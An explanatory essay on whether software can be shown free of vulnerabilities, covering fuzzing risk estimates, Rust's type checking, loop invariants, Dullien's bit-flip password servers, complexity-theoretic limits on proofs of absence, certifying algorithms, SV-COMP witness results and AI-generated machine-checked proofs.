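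Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, with AddressSanitizer as the oracle. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would produce new behaviour was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. No input had caused a crash. Since a first crash would be new behaviour, the chance that the next input causes a crash cannot be higher than the chance that it produces new behaviour.

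The estimate can be too low or too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that it can be far too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In the paper's invented example, the hundredth run enters a region that no earlier run had reached, and the number of pieces visited exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 runs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the older method's.

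Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Most modern fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and vary them, so the way they draw inputs changes during a campaign, and the chance of hitting a given error rises. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that the usual estimates then fall substantially below the true risk. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

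The estimate can also be badly wrong for a very simple program. Of the testers who run 10,000 random lengths on the unrepaired parser, 54% see no failure. Every length they tried took the same path, so f₁ is 0 and the estimated risk is zero, although the true risk is 1 in 16,384. The estimate is about right on average over many campaigns, because some of them hit a bad length once, but a tester usually has only one campaign. Böhme concedes that such programs are easy to construct but replies that typical programs do not look like them. However, the FFmpeg flaw closely resembles this case. According to Anthropic's account, which PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. Ordinary frames run that line without triggering it.

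### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Even a perfect estimate would answer a different question from the one the defender is asking. Let D(x) be the chance that the fuzzer generates input x, and let B be the set of bad inputs. The fuzzer's risk of a failure on its next input is

Σ D(x), summed over every x in B.

The universal claim is that B is empty. The sum can be arbitrarily small even when B is not empty, because the fuzzer may hardly ever generate the inputs in B. As with the parser, an attacker who knows a bad input sends it every time instead of drawing from D.

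Böhme says that the estimate applies only to an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. When Böhme wrote, Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz was already running about 10 trillion inputs a day on some 50 projects, or roughly 200 billion per project. Böhme gives a 1 in 100 million chance of failure per input as an example of a level that a client might require. A fuzzer running 200 billion inputs a day would hit such a failure about 2,000 times a day.

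The estimate is also limited to failures that the oracle can recognise and inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme gives the example of a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never trigger it. OSS-Fuzz now covers more than 1,300 projects, and GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that projects fuzzed for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities.

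### Testing every input

Böhme quotes John Rushby's explanation, from the early 1990s, of why it is hard to generalise from software tests. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads because a slightly different load has only a slightly different effect. A program's behaviour can change abruptly with a small change in input. For example, the unrepaired parser handles a length of 65,531 correctly but fails at 65,532. One way round this problem is to test every case.

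This is more practical than it sounds. Dawson (2014), in *There's Only Four Billion Floats*, recommended testing functions on every 32-bit floating-point number, the format in which computers commonly store fractions. The occasion was a fast new function for rounding numbers up, whose author had advertised it as correct. It gave wrong answers for many inputs, including the number one. A comment in the test code of Oil Shell puts the time for such a test at 12 minutes on one processor thread, which is about 6 million inputs a second. At that speed:

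| Size of input | Number of inputs | Time to test all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.01 seconds |
| 32 bits | 4,294,967,296 | 12 minutes |
| 64 bits, or two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 98,000 years |

A million machines could test every input in the 64-bit case in about five weeks. But a message of only 100 bytes has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible contents, too many to test with any feasible number of machines.

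Each test also needs an oracle. *A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (2020) checked its functions on every 16-bit input against a much slower library that calculates to 2,000 bits of precision. *RLIBM-32* (2021) extended the approach to produce functions that are correct on all 32-bit inputs, and described checking every 64-bit input as an open research problem.

### A proof in every build

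For memory errors, type checking takes much less work, and programmers use it every day, mostly without thinking of it as proof. A type system is a set of rules about which operations a program may apply to which data. The compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, checks these rules and rejects code that breaks them.

In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. The compiler works out from the source code where that happens and where each reference to the value is still in use. It rejects the program if a reference could outlive the value along any branch. Because the compiler checks every branch, regardless of which inputs lead there, the result holds for all inputs. Positions within a block of memory are harder to check in advance because they often depend on the input, so the compiler inserts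 a check that stops the program before an out-of-bounds access.

The argument has two parts:

1. For every program P that passes the rules and every input x, P(x) commits no memory error.
2. This program passes the rules.

Part 1 is a hard theorem about the language, but researchers have to prove it only once. Part 2 is a routine check of the program's text, and how long it takes depends on the text's length and structure, not on the number of possible inputs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that researchers have formally verified Rust's rules but not the compiler that enforces them. The compiler bug that Claude found shows that this difference matters. Programmers can also exempt sections of a program from the rules.

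If the unrepaired parser were written in Rust, the faulty sum could still make it reserve three bytes for a message of 65,535 bytes, but the program would stop at the fourth byte. An attacker who could have taken over the machine would then only be able to crash the parser, which breaks a different rule.

A type system can rule out undefined behaviour, meaning operations, such as memory errors, to which a language assigns no meaning. According to figures that Böhme cites, undefined behaviour causes 72% of the exploits seen in real attacks and 70% of Chrome's vulnerabilities. In return, the program runs some extra checks, and the programmer has to rewrite some safe programs that the compiler rejects. Code with other kinds of flaws, such as a login function that admits everybody, can still pass every check.

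### A loop and its invariant

Proving that a program follows a rule the language doesn't enforce requires reasoning about that particular program. Loops are the main difficulty, because a few lines of code can run any number of times.

Suppose the repaired parser receives its n bytes in chunks, and the sender chooses the size of each chunk. A variable called used counts the bytes copied so far. It starts at 0, and for each chunk of c bytes the parser does the following:

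1. If c > n − used, reject the message and stop.
2. Copy the c bytes into memory, starting at position used.
3. Add c to used.

There are 2⁹⁹ ways to divide 100 bytes into chunks, so testing each one is out of the question. The proof instead uses an invariant, a statement that is true before the first round of the loop and remains true after every round. Here the invariant is

0 ≤ used ≤ n.

The invariant is true at the start, when used is 0. Assume it is true before some round. If the chunk passes the check, then c ≤ n − used, so used + c ≤ n. The copy therefore ends within the first n bytes of the (n + 4)-byte block, and the new value of used is at most n. By induction, the invariant is true before every round, however many there are, and no copy writes outside the block.

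The check computes n − used, which cannot wrap round because the invariant guarantees that used is never more than n. The check "if used + c > n" looks equivalent, but its sum can wrap. In 16-bit arithmetic with n = 200 and used = 100, a chunk of 65,500 bytes makes the sum 64, so the parser would accept the chunk and write far out of bounds. Anyone trying to prove that version safe would get stuck at the addition.

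Finding the invariant for such a proof can take ingenuity, but checking the proof is then routine. AI systems can now do much of this work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that in the four-day compiler proof mentioned earlier, the AI agent set up the inductions and case analyses itself, and the human guided it in ordinary language when it got stuck.

### Dullien's two password servers

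The proofs so far assume that the attacker can only send inputs. Dullien considers a much stronger attacker, who can pause the password server at any moment and flip any one bit of its memory outside a few protected cells that stand for the processor's registers. Against this attacker, the linked-list version of the server fails and the plain-table version holds.

In the linked-list version, each entry has three cells, holding a password, a secret and a link to the next entry. The attack begins with ordinary requests, storing and withdrawing entries until one of the attacker's own lies directly before the victim's in memory. It then goes as follows:

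1. The attacker flips a bit in the link that leads to this entry, so that it points one cell too far.
2. The server now treats the attacker's stored secret as a password, the link after it as a secret, and the victim's password as a link.
3. The attacker sends the misread "password", which the attacker knows. The server prints the "secret" and releases the entry.
4. Releasing an entry means overwriting its link with the position of the next free entry. In Dullien's example this is 12, and it lands on the victim's password.
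5. The attacker sends 12 as a password and receives the victim's secret.

The server ran only its own instructions, in an order its program allows, so a defence that stops attackers from diverting the program to other code would not have helped.

The table version has no links, and the server searches the table from the top. For this version, Dullien proves a claim about all attackers. For each effect a flip can have, the proof describes an attacker who can't cause flips but gets at least the same output with at most 10,000 extra requests. For instance, if the flip alters a secret whose password the attacker knows, the attacker could have withdrawn the entry and stored an altered one. A flip can also make two stored passwords equal, which the design never allows, but even then the server can only return what some sequence of requests without a flip would also have produced.

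The flip therefore helps the attacker at most as much as about 10,000 extra guesses at a 32-bit password, which have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of succeeding. Dullien draws a stronger conclusion, that the flip helps less than knowing one bit of the secret, which would double the attacker's chance. This follows for attacks of at least 10,000 turns, but in shorter ones the attacker's initial chance is so small that 10,000 extra guesses could more than double it.

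The proof has gaps that a proof checker would have rejected. It assumes that the server is secure when nobody flips a bit, and it leaves the reader to check two lemmas about the possible states by inspecting the code. In an earlier talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) listed the states a flip can produce but left out the one with two equal passwords.

Still, the result shows that absence proofs can cover powerful attackers, at least for a program of 45 lines. It also shows the difference between correctness and non-exploitability. In Dullien's terms, a program is provably correct if no input alone can put it into a weird state, and non-exploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach is harmless. The linked-list server could be correct and would still leak its secrets if an attacker flipped one bit. A drawback of the table is that the server may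 have to search all 5,000 entries for each request.

### Whether only a proof will do

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what counts as a proof. Testing all 65,536 lengths is a proof by cases, if someone has also shown that nothing else affects the result. A successful Rust build completes a proof whose difficult part was already done. If these count, premise 3 is close to true, but premise 4, that proofs are harder to get than exploits, is false in many cases. A compiler can rule out memory errors in a program faster than most people could find one. If only a specially written deductive proof counts, premise 4 is more plausible but premise 3 is false. The pessimistic argument needs both premises, but they are plausible together only if "proof" has a different meaning in each.

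A defender can also remove a feature, which makes it trivial to prove that no input can exploit it. If a company deletes the parser from its server, no message can make the parser write out of bounds. The company still has to check that it deleted every copy, but this is usually easier than checking that the code was correct. The company also loses whatever the feature was good for.

Böhme rejects the demand for certainty and proposes measuring security by what an attack costs. A phone maker cannot prove that nobody will break its protections, but after two decades of new defences, access that was once enough to take over a phone is now only the start of a year's work. If the maker offers a large reward for a working attack and nobody claims it, that is evidence that attacks cost more than the reward. This is a sensible way to judge systems that are too large to prove anything about, but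 the evidence goes out of date because better tools can make the same attack cheap even if the phone hasn't changed.

### Monitoring, recovery and isolation

Some defences don't depend on a claim about every possible run of the program they protect. A monitor only has to check the current run. Dullien prefers monitors that detect corrupted memory and immediately stop the program to defences that block one particular technique, because an attacker who finds a way round such a block can reuse that workaround. Recovery can help even after an attack succeeds. A hospital with good backups can restore records that an attacker has encrypted, whatever flaw let the attacker in, but it can't make stolen records secret again.

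Isolation limits what a compromised program can reach. A browser may run each website's code in a separate process with few permissions, and a cloud company may give each customer a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. Even if the program inside has many vulnerabilities, an attacker who exploits one still has to break out of the process or virtual machine.

These defenses still depend on a universal claim. The defender must now know that no program inside the compartment, however hostile, can affect anything outside it, that the monitor catches every breach of its rule, and that no attacker can alter the backups. In one way, the claim about the compartment is harder to establish than the original, since it covers every program an attacker could write as well as every input to one program.

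Researchers have proved the core of the operating system seL4 correct, but it is much smaller than Chrome or Linux. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists Chrome at about 50 million lines of code, Linux at about 40 million, and Firecracker, which Amazon uses to keep its customers' programs apart, at 50,000. It lists the seL4 core, whose main job is to isolate programs from one another, at about 10,000.

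A small line count can understate how much code the isolation depends on. KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, has 150,000 lines, but it runs inside the Linux kernel with the kernel's full privileges, so a flaw elsewhere in the kernel can undo the isolation if a virtual machine can reach it. Isolation also doesn't protect anything in the same compartment as the flaw. For example, an attacker who takes over the process that displays a bank's website gets access to the customer's account details, because that process already holds them.

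## Whether proofs of absence must be longer or harder to find

A proof can be harder to get than an exploit because even the shortest proof is too long to write down, or because a short proof exists but takes enormous effort to find. Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that proofs are harder to get than exploits, covers both cases. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and space problems require, treats them separately and supports the claim about length much better than the claim about effort.

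### NP and coNP

Suppose a program accepts inputs of at most n bits and runs for at most t steps. Let the size of a question about this program be the length of the program's text plus n plus t. Complexity theorists count a procedure as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

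A question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this program have an exploit?" is in NP, with the exploit as the certificate. The exploit has at most n bits, and checking it means running the program for t steps and consulting the oracle. A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. "Is this program free of exploits?" is in coNP, because an exploit certifies the answer "no". The definition of coNP does not guarantee a short certificate for "yes", the answer the defender hopes for. A record of the program's run on every possible input would certify it, but that record would be far too long unless the inputs are very short.

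Some programs make the defender's question as hard as any in coNP. Given a logical formula F with m true-or-false variables, one can write a program that reads m bits, evaluates F on them, and writes out of bounds if F is true. An exploit for this program is a set of values that makes F true. The program is safe exactly when F is false for every set of values, meaning "not F" is a tautology, a formula that is always true. Short safety proofs for all programs of this kind would therefore give short proofs of all tautologies.

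### Cook and Reckhow's theorem

*The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) gives a theorem about whether all tautologies have short proofs. The theorem uses a very broad definition of a proof system, which *Complexity of Propositional Proofs* states in terms of a checker that takes a formula and a candidate proof and accepts or rejects in polynomial time. The checker must accept at least one proof for every tautology and reject every candidate proof for any other formula. The proofs can be in any format.

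A proof system is polynomially bounded if there is a polynomial p such that every tautology of length n has a proof of length at most p(n). By Cook and Reckhow's theorem, a polynomially bounded proof system for tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP. The argument has two directions:

1. Suppose such a system exists. Its short proofs are certificates that a formula is a tautology, so "Is this formula a tautology?" is in NP. Cook had shown in 1971 that a computer can quickly translate every question in coNP into one about tautologies. Every question in coNP is then also in NP, and swapping "yes" and "no" gives the converse.
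2. Suppose NP = coNP. Then "Is this formula a tautology?" is in NP, so every tautology has a short certificate that some fast checker accepts. That checker is the proof system.

Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system is polynomially bounded, and most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, whatever proof format defenders choose, some safe programs have no short proof of safety in it. Every vulnerable program, by contrast, has a short exploit. This is the best theoretical support for premise 4.

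This support is limited because the theorem concerns the worst cases as programs grow. Programs without short proofs could be rare, and the theorem doesn't identify any of them. Proof length also depends on the proof system. A standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, a simple system behind many automatic provers, needs exponentially long proofs of this principle. But Cook and Reckhow had already shown how to avoid such growth in a system where proofs can abbreviate formulas and use those abbreviations to define new ones.

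### The effort of searching

A short exploit may also be very hard to find. Trying every n-bit input takes 2ⁿ runs, and a method that found an exploit in polynomial time whenever one existed would imply that P = NP.

However, a method that always found exploits quickly would also let defenders quickly prove that a program has none. If it found no exploit, none would exist, and the record of its run would be a short proof of that. Cook and Reckhow point out that if P = NP, an algorithm could similarly tell, in time polynomial in n, whether a given statement of set theory has a proof of length n or less.

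An attacker who can choose among targets doesn't need a method that always works. A method that found exploits in a tenth of vulnerable programs would be very useful to such an attacker, though its failure on a particular program wouldn't prove that program safe. A prover that succeeded on a tenth of safe programs would help only the defenders who happened to run those programs. The attacker's advantage here comes from the freedom to choose a target, not from any difference between NP and coNP.

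### A proof of 200 terabytes

A striking example of the difference in length comes from pure mathematics. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as with 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham began asking whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, and offered $100 for the answer. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

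The certificate for 7,824 is the colouring itself. At one bit per number it takes 978 bytes, and a computer can check it in a second. The proof for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much.

To produce the proof, the researchers gave each number a true-or-false variable for its colour. Each triple imposes two constraints: at least one of its numbers is red, and at least one is blue. After simplification, 3,745 variables remained, which still allow 2³⁷⁴⁵ colourings. One program divided these into a million cases and then into billions of smaller ones, choosing splits that forced the colours of many other numbers. A second program showed that each small case was impossible. Each line of its proof adds or deletes a constraint, and the checker confirms that if any solutions exist before a constraint is added, at least one remains afterwards. The proof ends with a constraint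 that nothing can satisfy. A separate proof shows that the million cases cover every possibility.

The search took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores, and checking the proof took about 16,000 hours. The researchers also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, which lists the cases but leaves out the reasoning for each. Anyone who downloads it must regenerate the proof before checking it, which takes about 13,000 hours. Regenerating and checking the proof therefore take about 29,000 hours in total, not much less than the search, so a certificate's length is not very informative unless we also know how long it takes to check.

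Two hundred terabytes is the size of the proof that Heule and colleagues found, and nobody has shown that a shorter one is impossible. They leave open whether a proof that a person could read exists. Part of the argument is already short. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, and 625 and 7,800 share the other. Since

5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

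the number 7,825 cannot have either colour. The enormous part is showing that those four numbers have no other choice, and an unknown theorem might do that in a page.

Finding the colouring was also hard. The previous record, from 2015, reached 7,664. When Heule and colleagues divided the case of 7,824 into a million subproblems, only one contained any solutions. They first estimated that the proof for 7,825 would take 300,000 hours, then cut this almost tenfold by adjusting how their program split the problem.

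### Programs without a time limit

Without limits on input length and running time, the two claims differ even more. If an exploit exists, a tester can still find it by running the first k inputs for k steps each in round k. Some round will reach the exploit, because it is a particular input that breaks the rule after a finite number of steps. If no exploit exists, the search never ends.

No procedure can confirm every true claim of absence. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Given such a predictor H, one could write a program that applies H to its own text and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong. For any program M, one can also write a second program that runs M and then writes out of bounds. This second program is safe exactly when M never stops.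 If some procedure confirmed every true claim of safety, a tester could run it alongside the search for exploits. One of the two would always finish and show whether M stops, which would solve the halting problem.

In 1953, Henry Rice generalised the result to every property of the function a program computes, such as "never outputs the number 7", that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem does not strictly cover out-of-bounds writes, because they depend on how a program computes its results, but the construction with M does.

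It also follows that some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given formal system. Let T be a system of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Assume that T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and strong enough to describe how programs run.

1. T never proves that a vulnerable program is safe. An exploit is a finite run that T can follow step by step, so T would also prove the program vulnerable, which would be a contradiction.
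2. If T had a proof for every safe program, a computer could list all of T's proofs in order and eventually confirm every true claim of safety. No procedure can do that.
3. So at least one safe program has no safety proof in T.

Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 yields an example. Suppose a program searches all the proofs in T for one of 0 = 1, and writes out of bounds if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program is safe. To prove it safe, T would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system of this kind. A stronger system can prove this program safe, but there will be other safe programs that it cannot prove safe.

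A real computer has finite memory and therefore finitely many states, so a tester could in principle prove that a vulnerability is absent by following every sequence of states until it repeats. But such a proof could be impractically long, because even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

### Omohundro's appeal to completeness

Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, has drawn the opposite conclusion from another of Gödel's theorems, the completeness theorem. He argues that it guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that holds of a system. The two theorems are compatible because they use different notions of truth.

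Axioms usually have more than one model, meaning a structure in which they are all true. The standard axioms of arithmetic, for example, are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of structures that contain additional "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. By the completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from the axioms exactly when it is true in every model. By the incompleteness theorem, if a list of axioms is consistent, can be generated by a computer, and covers enough arithmetic, then some true statement about the ordinary whole numbers has no proof from those axioms.

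The program that searches T for a contradiction shows how both can be right. No real run of it ever writes out of bounds. But in some of the models with additional numbers, the statement "the program writes out of bounds at step k" is true for one of those numbers k, a step that no real run reaches. The program's safety is not true in every model, so the completeness theorem doesn't provide a proof of it.

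Omohundro's claim is therefore correct if "holds" means that the property follows from the axioms describing the system, but wrong if it means that no actual run violates the property. If input length and running time are limited, every true safety claim can be proved by checking every case, without relying on the completeness theorem, though the proof may be far too long for anyone to write.

Omohundro's practical argument, which does not depend on the theorem, is that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. Whoever builds a safe one will therefore usually have had reasons for each part of the design, and can try to turn them into a proof. This argument is plausible, and it leads to the main reply to all these negative results.

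### The defender chooses the program

The theorems of Turing, Rice, and Cook and Reckhow are about arbitrary programs. They show, some only conditionally, that certain programs have no proof or no short one. A defender needs only one program that performs the required task and has a manageable proof. If the defender can't complete a proof, they can change the program.

Proving that the program built from the formula F is safe could be as hard as proving any tautology. Rust's compiler would add a check before the last step that stops the program if the address is out of bounds. With that check, the program has a two-line proof of memory safety that doesn't mention F, even though nobody knows whether any values make F true. Similarly, a counter that stops a program after a million steps makes it easy to prove that the program doesn't run for ever.

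Determining whether the new program ever stops early is exactly as hard as answering the old question about memory. But, as with the parser in Rust, the worst outcome is now an interruption, which is an improvement for most software.

The reply has limits, because most defenders run old programs that others wrote without any proof in mind, and attackers can concentrate on those. Some tasks also involve a hard question that no redesign can remove. Public-key encryption, for example, lets strangers send secret messages using a key that everyone can see. A proof that no fast attack can break such a scheme would also prove that P ≠ NP, since if P = NP, a computer could quickly work out a matching private key. Proofs about software that relies on such encryption therefore usually have to assume that the encryption is secure.

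### Short certificates for both answers

For many problems, a certificate that no solution exists is about as convenient as a certificate that one does. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) starts with a colouring problem simpler than the one about triples. Suppose an engineer must divide 100 computers between two networks so that no two conflicting computers share a network. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign them, and any assignment that works is its own certificate. If none works, there is always a closed loop of conflicts with an odd number of links, such as three computers that all conflict with one another. This loop is a certificate that no assignment works, because the computers around it would have to alternate between the networks, and after an odd number of steps the first would have to be in both.

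A short procedure finds one certificate or the other, taking each connected group of computers in turn:

1. Put any computer in network A, everything that conflicts with it in B, everything that conflicts with those in A, and so on, recording which computer determined each placement.
2. Check every conflict. If each one joins A to B, output the division.
3. If two conflicting computers are in the same network, trace both back to the starting computer. The two paths and the conflict form an odd loop.

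The Pythagorean problem also asks for a division into two groups, but each of its constraints involves three numbers instead of two. This difference removes the guarantee of a short certificate when no such division exists.

Simultaneous equations are another example. The equations x + y = 3 and 2x + 2y = 7 have infinitely many candidate solutions, and the multipliers −2 and 1 are a certificate that none of them works. Multiplying the first equation by −2 and adding the second gives 0 = 1. Every unsolvable system of linear equations has such multipliers, and the usual method of solving these systems can be adapted to produce them.

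A certificate of absence is sometimes longer, but only moderately. A program can prove that a forbidden phrase occurs in a text by giving one number, the phrase's position. It can prove that the phrase is absent by listing one mismatched character for each place where the phrase might start. A text of a billion characters would need roughly a billion numbers, which a computer can check in about the time it takes to read the text.

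### Certifying algorithms

The procedure for dividing the computers is a certifying algorithm. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y, which the user has to trust. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate w, and a separate checker accepts only if w proves that y is the right answer for x. The checker is often simple enough to verify formally even when verifying the main program isn't feasible. The user only needs to know why an odd loop rules out a valid division, not why an odd loop always exists when there is no valid division.

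Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach for LEDA, a library of algorithms, after finding a bug in its program for testing whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms.

The approach replaces a universal claim about the main program with the universal claim that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If a bug makes the main program return a wrong answer, the user finds out but is left without a correct one. McConnell and colleagues also prove that every deterministic program has a certifying version that is about as fast, in a weak sense of "certifying". But the construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, so it doesn't help a defender who lacks that proof. For some problems, producing certificates also made the computation slower. The fastest known certifying test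 for one kind of network connectivity took time proportional to the square of the network's size, while ordinary tests took time proportional to the size.

A problem that is hard in the worst case, with no guarantee of short certificates, can still have large and interesting instances whose answers can be proved. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. McConnell and colleagues cite a certified shortest tour of 85,900 cities. A heuristic found the tour, and other researchers then proved that no shorter one exists by dividing the possible tours into groups and calculating a minimum length for each group.

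### Witnesses in the software verification competition

The annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, provides data on both kinds of certificate for programs. Each tool receives a program and a rule, such as that arithmetic on signed numbers never overflows, and has 15 minutes of processor time to decide whether the program obeys the rule. The tool usually has to support its answer with a certificate, which the competition calls a witness whether the answer is yes or no. According to UNSW's course *COMP6131 Software Security Analysis* (2026), a violation witness gives a path of concrete inputs that breaks the rule, while a correctness witness gives invariants that prove the rule holds. For the parser that receives its message in chunks, 0 ≤ used ≤ n is such an invariant.

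Other tools, called validators, then check the witness. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that validators had 90 seconds for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness. The organisers had shortened the limit for correctness witnesses from 15 minutes the year before, to encourage witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem. The organisers know the right answers in advance, but where the rules require a witness, a right answer earns points only if at least one validator confirms it.

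The 2026 competition included 36,402 tasks with programs in C. For the three highest-ranked tools on each kind of answer, the results were:

| Answer | Tool | Right answers accepted | Right answers with an unconfirmed witness | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program breaks the rule | Symbiotic | 7,378 | 52 | 99.3% |
| | CPAchecker | 7,668 | 454 | 94.4% |
| | UAutomizer | 4,864 | 569 | 89.5% |
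| The program obeys the rule | UAutomizer | 11,686 | 167 | 98.6% |
| | Goblint | 10,364 | 352 | 96.7% |
| | Mopsa | 9,766 | 26 | 99.7% |

On these figures, validators confirm correctness witnesses about as often as violation witnesses. But the comparison is biased toward correctness witnesses, because the competition has no usable format for them under some rules and accepts a correct answer without one. These cases include memory safety, the rule that matters most for many exploits, and multi-threaded programs. Those two categories alone contain more than 4,500 programs that obey the rule being checked. From 2027, SV-COMP will require validation of correctness witnesses for some rules about multi-threaded programs and for proofs that a program eventually stops.

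The rates also change from year to year. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) reports that CPAchecker's share for violations was 99.1% in the 2025 results. It fell to 94.4% in 2026, but the organisers had changed the mix of tasks and the witness formats before that competition, so the fall need not mean that CPAchecker's violations had become harder to check.

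The category for arithmetic overflow gives a fairer comparison, because tools there must provide a witness for both answers. Validators confirmed 6,700 correct answers from the winner, UParalizer, and left only 22 unconfirmed. According to SV-COMP (2026), 4,544 of the programs in this category obey the rule and 3,674 break it, so validators must have confirmed at least 98.9% of UParalizer's correct answers of each kind, no matter how the 22 were divided. But about three-quarters of the programs come from a collection of small artificial tests, which are much simpler than a browser or an operating system.

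Checking correctness witnesses and violation witnesses took similar amounts of time. As a validator, CPAchecker took about 19 seconds on average to settle a correctness witness and 13 seconds to settle a violation witness. The shorter time limit for violation witnesses may explain some of the difference. Validators can also be wrong. UAutomizer, the highest-ranked validator of correctness witnesses, settled 74,061 of them and confirmed 11 that the competition counted as wrong.

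The best tool for finding violations scored 64% of the available points, and the best tool for proving correctness scored 53%. These percentages are only a rough guide to how hard each kind of answer was to find, because the scoring penalises a wrong claim of correctness twice as heavily as a false alarm, and the tools' developers help choose the tasks. But they suggest that on programs of this size, proofs of absence are somewhat harder to find than violations, though the difference is much smaller than the Pythagorean example might lead one to expect.

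## How AI turns tests into proofs, and what the proofs cost

The competition's programs are small, but premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, that proofs are harder to get than exploits, mainly concerns large programs. For years the usual evidence for it was the cost of a single project, the proof of the operating-system core seL4.

### Twenty person-years for seL4

seL4's developers proved that its C code never behaves in a way its specification forbids. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, put the effort at about two person-years to build the system and twenty to verify it. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof.

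At seL4's rate, one person verifies 435 lines of C a year, so verifying the 40 million lines of Linux would take about 92,000 person-years. The actual figure would probably be higher, because the parts of a larger system interact in more ways.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this. When the checker rejects a bad proof, the model tries again. Human experts had taken several months and 4,200 lines to prove that one step of the CertiRocq compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Claude, working as an agent, proved the same about a closely related step in 94.5 hours and, by Paraskevopoulou's count, about 6,000 lines. The comparison somewhat favors Claude, since it had the experts' proof as a template.

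### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A proof also needs a statement to prove, and writing one for an existing library is skilled work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a way to avoid most of that work, developed with the formal-methods company Theorem. Projects in Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz already maintain fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed generated inputs to the code under test. Each harness comes with an implicit claim, that no input makes it crash, and the two companies turned that claim into a theorem. Lim and colleagues describe the steps:

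1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It builds in sanitizers, which turn a bad memory access into a crash.
2. A tool joins the resulting machine code to a formal model of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof for the proof checker Rocq.
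4. If Claude runs into a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude sets about proving that one.
5. Rocq accepts or rejects the finished proof.

With B for the compiled program, the theorem has roughly this form:

∀x with |x| < 64 MB, ∀e ∈ E: B, run on x under e, exits normally.

Here e stands for whatever the model does not specify, including how the operating system responds and where data lies in memory. Exiting normally rules out crashes, memory errors, failed assertions and endless loops. The 64 MB limit is a setting that anyone can raise, but they then have to regenerate the theorem and repeat the proof.

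Some harnesses check for more than memory errors. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that the library recovers the original input when it decompresses what it compressed.

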